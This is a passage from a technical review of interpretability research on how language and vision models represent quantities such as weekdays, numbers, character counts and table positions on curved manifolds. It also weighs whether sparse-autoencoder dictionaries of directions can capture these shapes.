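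The researchers then fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle, (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7), where a is the number of the day. To make the model answer a Monday prompt as if it were about Friday, they moved these two coordinates to Friday's point and replaced the rest of that token's activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a Friday prompt. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token. They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, and the answers indicated that the angle encodes the day.

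The plane from the SAE cluster also worked. Engels and colleagues scored each intervention by the model's preference for the original answer over the new one, so a negative score means the model preferred the new answer. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the SAE plane scored −2.01 and the fitted map −2.58. At layer 6, where they reused both without refitting, the SAE plane scored −2.32 and the fitted map 0.03. Because the SAE plane still worked two layers away, it is less likely to be an artifact of the fit.

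These results show that two coordinates are enough to determine which day the model starts from, but not how the model adds. It might rotate the point around the circle, similar to how small networks trained only on modular addition work, or it might first convert the day into another format.

### Circles for numbers and addition

Numbers also seem to lie on circles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark concluded that language models store each number on a helix, a curve that circles while moving steadily in another direction. According to a summary by the research institute IAIFI, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two integers from 0 to 99. The helix has several frequencies, and the models add using what the paper calls the "Clock" algorithm.

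A clock algorithm adds numbers by adding angles. It represents a by the angle α = 2πa/T on a circle of period T, and b by β = 2πb/T. The identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and the matching one for sine give the position of a + b from products of the two numbers' coordinates. With T = 10, this position determines the last digit of the sum.

IAIFI describes the algorithm as fully verified by causal interventions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) instead lists the paper among those that focus on the geometry of numbers without showing how a model implements or uses it. Both descriptions could be fair, since intervening on a helix can show that it affects the answer without identifying which parts of the network do the addition.

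Feucht and colleagues investigated whether Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by moving around the circle of months. They used distributed alignment search, which finds a few directions that carry a single variable. The test is to copy an activation's component along those directions from one prompt to another. If the directions carry the starting month, copying from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

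Just before the MLP of layer 18 (the part of the layer that processes each token separately), the starting month and the number of months to add could be isolated at the last token with over 95% accuracy. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while the answer could be isolated almost perfectly. The addition therefore seems to happen in this MLP. The circle of months was present at the month's own token throughout the network but did not appear reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

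The model seems to compute an ordinary sum before converting it to a month. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant component from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the month that 14 corresponds to. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. Sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both correspond to March. Even on questions like "twenty months after October", which the model got wrong, 63% of the interventions revealed the correct sum.

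Circles still matter in this process, but their periods suit decimal arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on addition problems to recover the sine and cosine of 2πn/T, where n is the sum, and succeeded for T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A sum of 14 is at position 0 on the circle with period 2, at 4 on the circles with periods 5 and 10, and at 14 on the circles with periods 20, 50 and 100. *Algorithms in a real LLM*, a post on a personal website, reports an independent reproduction of the probes.

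In the May 2026 post *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the interpretability company Goodfire used the same probes to steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. This worked only after the researchers enlarged the circles to ten times their natural radius. Goodfire treats the steering as proof that the network uses these structures, though it acknowledges in a footnote that the unnatural magnitudes leave the account incomplete. Steering at that strength shows that the circles can determine the answer, but not that they do so at their natural size.

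Better evidence comes from switching neurons off. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of those in its MLP, that write strongly to the directions carrying the sum. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. Each neuron multiplies two readings of the activation, and on the cyclic tasks about 17 of the 28 take the starting value from one reading and the amount to add from the other. The neurons divide into groups that match the periods. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off just those two shifted probability toward neighbouring answers with the wrong parity, as one would expect from a circle of period 2.

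These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who intervened at the day's own token in early layers. Llama 3.1 8B may read the starting day from a weekday circle, convert it to a number, add using the decimal circles, and convert the sum back into a day. Feucht and colleagues did not determine how the model does this last conversion, and they caution that other models may use a different mechanism.

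### How a Claude model breaks lines

The most detailed case is the prediction of line breaks. Many texts, such as old emails and source code, have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts the next token has to predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

Suppose lines in a document are limited to 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and the word "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line before "aluminum". The model receives only token numbers, with no character counts or visible margin, so it has to estimate the current line's length, the document's line width, and the next word's length. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15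 to 150 characters and found that the model predicted the line breaks well by the third line.

#### Storing the count

Gurnee and colleagues studied how the model stores the length of the current line by averaging its layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. Linear regression still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the points don't lie on a straight line, so an accurate linear readout is little evidence of the shape.

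The model builds this curve with attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each token's vector already reflects the token's length in characters. In the first layer, five heads do most of the counting. Each head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head, for instance, switches after about four tokens.

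Whether a head still attends to the line break roughly indicates how many tokens have followed it. The head in effect multiplies this token count by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects for the lengths of the tokens it attends to. Each head's output varies almost along a straight line, but the heads shift their attention away from the line break at different points, so the sum of their outputs is curved. These five heads predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers predict it with an R² of 0.97.

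#### Why the curve ripples

Placing 150 counts along a single ray would either require very long vectors or put neighbouring counts too close together to distinguish. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. A curve through a few dimensions is a compromise, and Gurnee and colleagues argue that the best such curve has ripples.

Ideally, the vector for each count would be similar to those of its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. If the counts lay on a circle, one could build this pattern of similarity by adding waves of many frequencies. With only a few dimensions, the best approximation keeps only the strongest waves, which makes the similarity overshoot and rebound, an effect engineers call ringing.

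For example, suppose the ideal similarity has a very narrow peak and there are five dimensions, enough for a constant and two frequencies. Two points separated by an angle Δ then have similarity (1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ)/5.

| Separation | 0° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

Gurnee and colleagues found that similarity between counts falls with distance and then partly recovers, as it does on the two-frequency curve for weekdays. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its close neighbours and repelled by the rest, and the points settled into a rippled curve. The real counts don't form a closed circle, and the model distinguishes large counts less finely than small ones. Even so, a fixed set of waves explains at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components,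 which explain as much variance as possible.

#### Detecting the edge

The token for each line break stores the width of the line it ends, on a curve similar to the one for the current count. A group of attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compares the two curves, which lets the model detect when it is near the edge.

An attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one weight matrix and an earlier token's activation by another, then takes the inner product of the results. The larger this score, the more the head attends to the earlier token. Suppose the current count i lies at the angle iω on a circle and the line width k lies at kω. If the head's weights rotate the count forward by εω, the score is

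cos((i + ε − k)ω),

which is largest when k − i = ε. With ε = 5, the head responds most strongly when five characters remain, whatever the width of the line. If the count and width were stored as lengths along a ray, the score would instead be proportional to i × k, which has no peak at any particular gap.

The actual curve has several frequencies, and a linear map can slide it along itself by rotating each frequency by the appropriate amount. This makes the curve's shape useful for this comparison as well as for storage. Gurnee and colleagues point out that most rippled curves, including those from their simulation, can't be slid along themselves this way.

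To test this account on the model's weights, the researchers trained probes for each count and each line width, then passed the probe vectors through the attention weights of a boundary head. The head's rotation aligned each count with a slightly larger width, as the account predicts. This result is partly weight-based, since the rotation comes from the model's parameters, but finding the count and width curves required activations.

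A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space accurately. For example, one gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain. The model uses about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset, and their combined output traces an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along perpendicular directions, so the model can use a flat boundary to separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, the boundary that Gurnee and colleagues computed from average activations predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

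#### Testing whether the model uses the curve

Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace that holds the character count from one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break, but changed little otherwise. As a control, they removed random subspaces of the same size. They also replaced the average activation for the true count with that for another count, at two tokens and three early layers, which changed whether the model broke the line. Replacing only the part within the six-dimensional subspace was enough. Similar experiments on the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining also worked.

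These interventions show that the model uses the information in the subspaces. They don't by themselves show that it uses the curve, because they would probably give the same results if the counts were 150 unrelated points in those subspaces. The evidence for the curve comes mainly from the boundary heads, whose weights shift all the counts by nearly the same amount. After finding one such head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would have to be others.

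They also used their account of the mechanism to disrupt the model's line-break prediction. The string "@@" is a delimiter in records of code changes, where some of the counting heads attend to it as well as to line breaks. Adding it to ordinary prose drew attention from these heads and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. Those that disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code, and strings that drew more attention from the heads tended to have larger effects.

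Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens.

### Curves for inferred quantities

The previous cases concern values that are stated in the text or can be counted directly. *The Shape of Beliefs* (February 2026) studies a quantity that the model has to estimate. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution.

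When the researchers varied the distribution's mean or standard deviation, the activations traced a smooth curve in each case. Linear probes distinguished nine different means with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. Adding the shifts along the two curves gave the wrong activations when both quantities changed, so the curves don't describe independent features that add.

The activations also followed changes in the model's estimate. The researchers switched the mean of the input numbers from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but their spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. The activations moved from the region for a mean of 300 to the region for 700 along a path that reflected this temporary uncertainty.

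The task does not require the curve for the mean to bend. For normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the log-probability of each number changes linearly with the mean, apart from a term that is the same for every number. A straight line in log-probability space between the distributions with means 300 and 700 therefore passes through a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same standard deviation. The curvature in the activations must come from how the model encodes the distributions, perhaps partly because it rescales activations before producing its output.

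Moving activations along the curve preserved the shape of the predicted distribution better than moving them in a straight line. This comparison was at the last layer, which feeds directly into the output, so it shows that the final step depends on the curve, but not that earlier layers compute with it.

### Mixed results for ordered features

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, July 2026) tested whether the findings about character counts extend to other ordered variables: bracket nesting depth, indentation in Python code, rows and columns in tables, and the order of magnitude of numbers. The study used Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

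Bracket depth seemed to give the clearest result. In all three models, one principal component explained over 90% of the variance between the average activations for different depths. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 15 of the 20 SAE features that varied most with depth responded selectively to particular depths. Bassi and Tomar interpret this as SAE features tiling a one-dimensional manifold.

This result is better evidence that the models distinguish being inside brackets from being outside them than that they keep a detailed count. The average activations for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and depth 0 stands apart. If all but one of a set of points coincide, a single component explains all of their variance, whether or not they lie on a curve. Probes for depth scored at least 99% on their training data but only 53 to 57% on new data. Bassi and Tomar suggest that depth is available from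 the bracket token itself, but the same bracket can occur at many depths.

Table columns are a stronger case. One component again explains most of the variance, and probes identify the column in new data with at least 98% accuracy. For indentation, the Gemma models need two or three components to do the same, and probes reach about 94% accuracy. In Qwen3-4B, some attention heads greatly change the distances between indentation levels but keep the levels in order, which resembles the operation in the line-breaking model.

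A number's order of magnitude showed no clear manifold. Its average activations needed four or five components and had no obvious order, although probes recovered the value moderately well, with an R² between 0.54 and 0.69 on new data. In the Gemma models, none of the 20 leading SAE features rose or fell steadily with magnitude. Features that tile a curve should each peak somewhere along it, so the lack of steady trends is not strong evidence against a manifold. Bassi and Tomar also report irregular responses, which are better evidence that no orderly tiling exists.

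The absence of a curve for magnitude doesn't contradict the work on number helices. Bassi and Tomar put all the numbers from 10 to 99 in one category, for example, and averaging over that range would largely cancel any circles with periods of 2, 5 or 10.

Swapping the activation components that carry each variable also sharply reduced the probes' accuracy. For table columns in Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell by 83 percentage points from 94%, while swapping random components had almost no effect. But the experiment didn't measure the models' predictions, so it doesn't test whether the models use these features.

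### What the cases establish

The table summarises the evidence for each claim.

| Case | Shape is present | Value can be read out | Computation uses the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days and months | Yes | Yes | Yes, to identify the starting day or month; probably not to add in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Number helix | Yes, in three models | Yes | Interventions support it; the details are disputed |
| Decimal circles in Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Yes, for six periods | Yes, though steering needed unnatural magnitudes |
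| Character count | Yes, in six dimensions | Yes | Yes, with evidence from interventions and weights |
| Inferred mean | Yes | Yes | Only shown at the last layer |
| Table column and indentation | Yes, for average activations | Yes | Not tested |
| Bracket depth | Doubtful beyond inside and outside | Poorly on new data | Not tested |
| Order of magnitude | No clear shape | Moderately | Not tested |

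Researchers chose most of these cases because they already expected to find a simple shape. Days, months and hours are cyclic, and counts, means and table positions have a natural order. Feucht and colleagues picked cyclic concepts because earlier work had found circles for them. *The Shape of Beliefs* uses artificial lists of numbers and limits its comparison to models with a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999.

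Gurnee and colleagues chose a task that is common in training data and that the model performs well, because they thought such tasks were more likely to have clear mechanisms. They first tried to understand it with probes and interventions alone, but made little progress until they used dictionary features to identify which quantities to look for. They warn that their geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and is hard to apply to concepts without a known numerical scale.

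These studies therefore can't show how common manifold features are. Dooms and colleagues make a broader claim about prevalence using bilinear autoencoders. Of the cases here, only the search by Engels and colleagues began without a particular concept in mind, and even that search doesn't provide a reliable rate. When they ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by irreducibility, the circles for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th. Many clusters that scored as well or better had no such clear interpretation. Engels and colleagues could not tell whether they had failed to understand those clusters, whether their method had missed features with more than two dimensions, or whether interpretable manifolds are rare.

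## Whether a dictionary of directions can do the same work

A curved feature doesn't by itself refute the idea that networks represent everything with directions. A circle lies in a plane, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can cover it with directions that point to different parts of it. Gurnee and colleagues, who studied the line-breaking model, remarked that discrete features and curves can be equivalent descriptions. If that holds in general, researchers can keep using dictionaries of directions and treat a curve as a convenient way to describe several entries at once.

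The case that directions suffice rests on four premises:

- Every point on a manifold is a sparse sum of directions.
- The shape can be recovered from which directions fire together.
- The network's later layers read those directions.
- The resulting description is no longer than one that names the manifold.

A dictionary could satisfy some of these criteria and fail others. For example, it might reconstruct every activation accurately but lead to a long and confusing description of what the network does with them.

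### The atomic hypothesis

Peng and colleagues make the strongest case for a dictionary of directions. Their atomic hypothesis implies that all structure in activations, including curved shapes, can be rebuilt from one-dimensional features. They assume that each text uses at most K of M features, that no feature has a negative strength, and that no weighted sum of 2K or fewer directions comes close to cancelling out. In symbols, the last condition is ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list of weights v with at most 2K nonzero entries, where A is the dictionary and γ is a fixed positive number. Without it, two different sets of features could produce the same activation.

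They proved that the dictionary is essentially unique under these assumptions if features also combine freely. Any different dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly needs at least K active directions for some text, and at least 2K if it has fewer than M entries. They compare this to inventing words. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might coin one word for the pair, but would then need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", to describe a tree alone.

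An SAE's dictionary is usually too small to hold every feature. Peng and colleagues proved that, under additional assumptions, a dictionary of m directions still recovers any feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², this guarantee covers only on the order of √m features, or about 362 for a dictionary of 131,072. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

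Larger SAEs should therefore keep the features of smaller SAEs and add rarer features. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. In SAEs with 4,096 entries, 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron directions had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

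This persistence matters because local detectors on a curve need not settle at particular positions. Ten detectors could sit anywhere around a circle, and a larger dictionary could replace them with twenty narrower ones. The results suggest that most features aren't like this, but the overall rate of about 70% is low enough that some could be.

The uniqueness theorem also doesn't show that there is one correct way to divide a quantity represented by a curve into directions. It assumes that every set of K features can occur together, as topics can, but a single quantity can't have two values for the same token. For example, no token is both the tenth and the hundredth character of its line.

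### Curved shapes from feature strengths

Peng and colleagues argue that if the features contain all the information in an activation, any curved shape in the activations should also appear in the feature strengths. They gave the Gemini model 366 dates, from "January 1" to "December 31", and picked out twelve month-related features from the largest SAE. PCA of the twelve strengths recovered the structure that PCA finds in the raw 3,072-dimensional vectors. Eight features did the same for 374 colours written as hex codes, and also responded to multilingual texts and to paintings.

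In an idealised case, each month has a feature whose strength is 1 in the middle of the month and falls evenly to 0 by the middle of each neighbouring month. A date at the end of January has strengths of about 0.5 for January and February and 0 for the rest. By symmetry, the principal components of the dates' lists of twelve strengths are waves around the year, and the first two are a sine and a cosine with a period of one year. Plotting the dates on these two components gives a circle, even if the twelve feature directions are all perpendicular. The order comes entirely from the overlap between neighbours, so PCA would show no order among the months if exactly one feature fired on each date, always at the same strength.

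In this example, the first two components account for only 27% of the variance in the strengths, and the curve spans eleven dimensions. A plot of those two components would show a circle both for this curve and for a flat circle, so matching plots are weak evidence that two shapes have the same geometry.

Peng and colleagues also chose the features, and the range of colours, by exploratory inspection. Their demonstration shows that suitable groups of features exist, but not that someone who hadn't already thought of months would find the month features.

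### Room for all the directions

Covering every curve with local directions takes many directions, but the results of Garg and colleagues suggest that a layer can hold them. If at most k of m features are active at once, k² log m dimensions are enough, up to a constant, for linear probes to read them. Suppose a layer has a million features and each one splits into ten. If only one of the ten is active at a time, k stays the same and k² log m rises by only 17%. If the split also doubles the number of features active at once, k² log m more than quadruples.

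The number of dimensions needed grows quickly with the number of active features because the probes must be linear. Without that requirement, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions would be enough. Garg and colleagues proved that adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe does not remove this gap.

These capacity results also require the probe for each feature to give nearly zero for the others, which is impossible for local directions on a flat circle. For example, with unit vectors at 0°, 36° and 72°, the middle one equals 0.62 times the sum of the other two, so a probe that gives zero for both of them must also give zero for the middle one. Subtracting a threshold of 0.81 from the inner product with a direction and applying a ReLU partly solves this, because the resulting detector fires only within 36° of that direction. But this works only for a point of known intensity, with little interference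 from other features.

The obstacle is having more directions than dimensions. Local directions on a curve can be atomic only if they span about as many dimensions as there are directions, and Peng and colleagues' condition on sums of directions implies the same for any group of up to 2K directions. Being nearly parallel does not prevent directions from being read separately. Garg and colleagues constructed features that show this by letting the directions differ in many other dimensions and allowing longer vectors.

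### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues describe how an SAE might represent a manifold. In compact capture, a group of directions spans the manifold's subspace, and the SAE uses the whole group for every point. The group has no more directions than the manifold's embedding dimension, so two directions would capture a flat circle. In tiling, the group is larger and each direction responds to only part of the manifold.

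Tiling has two forms, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering and dilution. In shattering, the parts of the manifold that the directions cover hardly overlap, and one direction becomes inactive as the next becomes active. In dilution, several directions are active at each point, in overlapping sets, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

| | Compact capture | Shattering | Dilution |
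|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the group | At most the embedding dimension | Much larger | Much larger |
| Active at one point | The whole group | One or a few | Several, in overlapping sets |
| Pairs within the group | Fire together | Exclude each other | Some fire together, some exclude each other |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can provably capture a manifold under three conditions. Its dictionary must contain k directions that span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace. The inner product of any two directions in the dictionary must be less than 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. The SAE must also reconstruct points on the manifold with a small error. An ideal sparse encoder then captures the manifold with an error of the same order.

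The limit on inner products applies to every pair of directions in the dictionary. It is 1/3 for a flat circle and 1/11 for a curve that spans six dimensions. When ten directions are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring directions have an inner product of 0.81, so a dictionary that tiles one circle this way exceeds the limit for every other manifold as well.

Ordinary SAEs also differ from the ideal encoder in that they cannot use negative strengths. Two directions with positive strengths reach only the points between them, so an SAE with a ReLU needs at least three directions to reach every point on a circle centred on zero.

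Even when capture is possible, the penalty on active directions can favour tiling, as Engels and colleagues reasoned about circles. With ten evenly spaced directions and one active at a time, the best reconstruction loses an average of 3.2% of the squared length of a point on the circle. With twenty directions, it loses 0.8%. In an SAE with many entries and a strong penalty on activity, the benefit of a sparser code may outweigh this small loss.

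### What trained SAEs did

Bhalla and colleagues first trained SAEs on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of points from four shapes in a 128-dimensional space. The SAEs had 512 directions and differed in how many they could use at once. Allowing only a few produced shattering, allowing an intermediate number came closest to capture, and allowing many produced dilution.

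The capture score peaked when the SAEs had about four active directions. That is surprisingly few, because the shapes have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so fully capturing four of them would take ten or eleven directions. Even the best SAEs in this comparison may therefore have fallen well short of full capture.

They then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text, and analyzed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They tested these SAEs on activations for known concepts such as temperature, age, colour, days and years. For each concept, they picked SAE directions one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variance, and measured how well the chosen directions reconstructed the manifold.

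The reconstruction kept improving well past the manifold's embedding dimension before it levelled off. The SAEs had therefore preserved the shapes but spread them over large, partly redundant groups of directions, which Bhalla and colleagues classify as dilution. This is good evidence that points on a manifold are at least approximately sums of directions, but it counts against the hope that SAEs will collect those directions into small groups.

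The features for years are harder to interpret. Most of the SAEs had some features that followed the last digit of the year, firing once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. A feature that fires in 1903, 1913 and 1923 could cover one part of a circle with a period of ten, but it doesn't cover a single stretch of the timeline. The arrangement may even favour the atomic view, because ten directions for digits and twenty for decades could together identify 200 years. This would take fewer directions than having one for each year, and it matches how people write dates.

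### Regrouping directions from co-activation

If an SAE spreads a manifold over many entries, researchers need a way to group those entries. Engels and colleagues grouped directions by cosine similarity. Bhalla and colleagues point out that this can fail because directions that capture a subspace may be perpendicular, as may directions that tile distant parts of a curve. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which features fire together.

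Simple counts of joint firing are misleading because some features fire on almost everything, and others fire together only because both accompany a third. Bhalla and colleagues therefore use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not. The probability of a whole pattern of activity is

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ ),

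where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to fire together after allowing for all the others, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if neither tells us anything more about the other.

Features on the same manifold should have strong couplings, whether positive or negative. Bhalla and colleagues fit the Ising model, divide the features into strongly coupled groups, and use PCA to check whether the activity in each group is low-dimensional. In one small test, they compared five measures of similarity on nine features, the top three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and the conditional probability of firing together separated the three concepts most clearly, while cosine similarity didn't separate them. The full procedure also recovered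 groups for temperature, colours and political bias, along with a previously unknown group for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific texts.

These results only partly support the premise that joint firing reveals the shape. In compact capture, the same directions fire at every point, so only how strongly they fire indicates the position. In tiling, the overlaps can show that the pieces form a ring, but they don't determine distances along it. Negative couplings are also ambiguous, because features such as those for Arabic and Korean text may exclude each other for reasons unrelated to a curve.

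Regrouping is also least reliable under dilution, where it is most needed. Capture and shattering produce groups with consistent couplings, but dilution mixes positive and negative couplings and may leave no clear groups. Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround.

### What later layers read

Linear probes can recover a feature that the next layer doesn't use, so capacity results alone can't show that later layers use a dictionary's directions. Garg and colleagues note that a layer can store exponentially many features, but a next layer with d neurons computes only d linear readings. Each layer must therefore do more than extract features one by one.

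Bhalla and colleagues tested the effect of moving Llama's activations along several manifolds. For temperature, they divided the examples into bins, averaged the activations in each, and moved a prompt's activation from one average to the next. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly. This shows that the model's output depends on position on the manifold, but it isn't evidence for curves over directions, because the path was made of straight segments between neighbouring averages. A dictionary with one direction for each bin could produce the same path by lowering the strength of one direction while raising that of the next.

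Adding a local direction without lowering another can move a point off the manifold. If we start at 0° on a circle of radius 1 and add one unit in the 36° direction, we reach a point at 18° that is nearly twice as far from the centre. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that leaving the manifold in this way helps explain why steering with single SAE features is often unreliable.

The line-break study provides stronger evidence about computation, because the weights of the boundary heads shift all character counts by nearly the same amount. A dictionary can describe this shift accurately as a long list of pairings between count directions and line-width directions, but the list wouldn't explain why the shift is nearly the same in every pairing.

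### The length of the description

Peng and colleagues measure the length of a description by the number of active directions. Their theorem compares dictionaries of directions only with each other, so a dictionary of planes or curves needs a different comparison. Suppose a network has 10,000 circular features, each in its own plane, and an activation contains one point from one of them. Specifying the circle takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. If each coordinate or strength takes eight bits, the options compare as follows.

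| Description | Bits | Average squared error, apart from rounding |
|---|---|---|
| A plane and two coordinates | 29.3 | None |
| Ten directions per circle, one active | 24.6 | 3.2% |
| Ten directions per circle, any two active | 48.2 | None |
| Ten directions per circle, two neighbours active | 32.6 | None |

The shortest description depends on the accuracy required. If an error of 3.2% is acceptable, it is a single local direction. An exact description takes two active directions and is much longer. Recording in the dictionary which directions are neighbours removes most of the extra length, but a dictionary with this information already identifies the manifold. The planes also need only 20,000 stored directions, compared with 100,000 for the tiles.

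Dictionary size also matters because the entries an SAE uses to refine a curve are not available for other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) analyzed this problem in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Scaling in the Presence of Feature Manifolds*. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i⁻ˢ, and giving it n directions leaves an error proportional to n^(−β). The total error is then smallest when the number of directions for feature i is proportional to i^(−s/(1 + β)).

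If β is greater than s − 1, most of the entries in a growing SAE go to new features. If β is less than s − 1, a few common manifolds occupy a fixed share of the entries however large the SAE becomes. The number of features represented then grows only as the size of the SAE to the power (1 + β)/s. For example, if s = 2 and β = 0.5, an SAE 100 times as large represents only about 32 times as many features.

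The danger therefore depends on how quickly the loss for a single manifold falls as it receives more directions. When one direction is active at a time, doubling the number around a circle divides the squared error by about four, so β is 2. For a shape with D intrinsic dimensions, β is about 2/D, so higher-dimensional shapes are more likely to take up an SAE's capacity. A manifold whose loss stops falling after a few directions poses no such danger. Michaud and colleagues offered only a preliminary discussion of whether real SAEs are in the harmful regime.

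The dictionaries of Peng and colleagues are somewhat reassuring. Their larger SAEs had about as many broad features as their smaller ones, plus a longer tail of specific features such as "Hash browns" and "John Coltrane", which don't look like pieces of a curve.

### The shapes an architecture can find

An SAE's design also affects which shapes it finds. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues this and describes a duality between SAE architectures and the geometry of concepts. Choosing an architecture amounts to assuming that concepts have a certain geometry, and the SAE is likely to miss or break up concepts that don't fit.

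A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that a flat boundary can separate. A TopK SAE keeps only the features with the largest responses. Without biases, doubling the length of an activation doesn't change which features respond most, so the SAE divides the space by angle. Bhalla and colleagues coloured the space around Llama's representations of the weekdays by the most active feature, and found that TopK SAEs divided it by angle while standard ReLU SAEs divided it with flat boundaries. The borders between days in such a picture therefore depend partly on the choice of SAE.

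Another type of dictionary uses points instead of directions. The strengths of its entries are positive and add up to one, so every reconstruction lies between the active points. Ten points around a circle approximate it reasonably well as a polygon, and enough points reveal the loop. The method fails when manifolds add. If an activation is the sum of a point on one circle and a point on another, ten directions for each circle make 20 entries, but a dictionary of points needs an entry for each combination, or 100. Bhalla and colleagues proved that such points generally don't lie near either circle, because each contains a contribution from both. Additive directions avoid this problem, which gives them an advantage over dictionaries of points.

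### Groups of directions as the unit

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) keep the additive decoder but replace single directions with blocks of several directions. An input activates a few blocks, and the directions within an active block can have any strengths, including negative ones. They call these networks block-sparse featurizers.

In the basic version, a linear encoder turns the activation into strengths, arranged in blocks of fixed size. The network treats each block's strengths as a vector, keeps the k blocks with the longest vectors, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by its direction and adds the results. The network selects blocks by length alone because the same plane has many possible pairs of axes, and the selection shouldn't depend on which pair the network learns.

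A second version requires the directions within a block to be perpendicular and uses the same weights, up to a scale, for encoding and decoding. A third replaces the fixed number of blocks with a threshold θ. It multiplies each block by 1 − θ/length, or by zero if that is negative. With θ = 1, a block with strengths (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (2.4, 3.2), which has the same angle. Subtracting 1 from each strength separately would give (2, 3) and change the angle by about three degrees.

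Fel and colleagues tested all three on artificial sums of known shapes. The blocks recovered individual shapes with an R² between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with 0.99 for an ideal method and about 0.53 for a TopK SAE. The SAE scored low partly because the comparison seems to match each shape with one direction, which can account for only half the variance of an evenly covered circle. Regrouping the SAE's directions might have raised its score.

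On activations from DINOv3, a vision model, all three versions gave shorter descriptions than direction-based methods, and the recovered concepts typically had two to four dimensions. This is direct evidence against the premise that directions give a description at least as short, although vision models may differ from language models. Fel and colleagues also found blocks that represent lighting and shadows. In a picture of a rabbit, one SAE direction picked out the face, while different positions within a single block corresponded to the nose and the eyes. Fel and colleagues used other blocks to steer SDXL, an image generator.

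Fel and colleagues' result for InceptionV1, an older vision model, fits the idea of equivalent descriptions best. They found that the model's curve detectors, neurons tuned to different orientations, all read from one continuous manifold, which also contains waves of additional frequencies. The local detectors are real components of the network, so later layers do receive a tiled version of the manifold. But a dictionary that listed only the detectors would miss the common source of their inputs.

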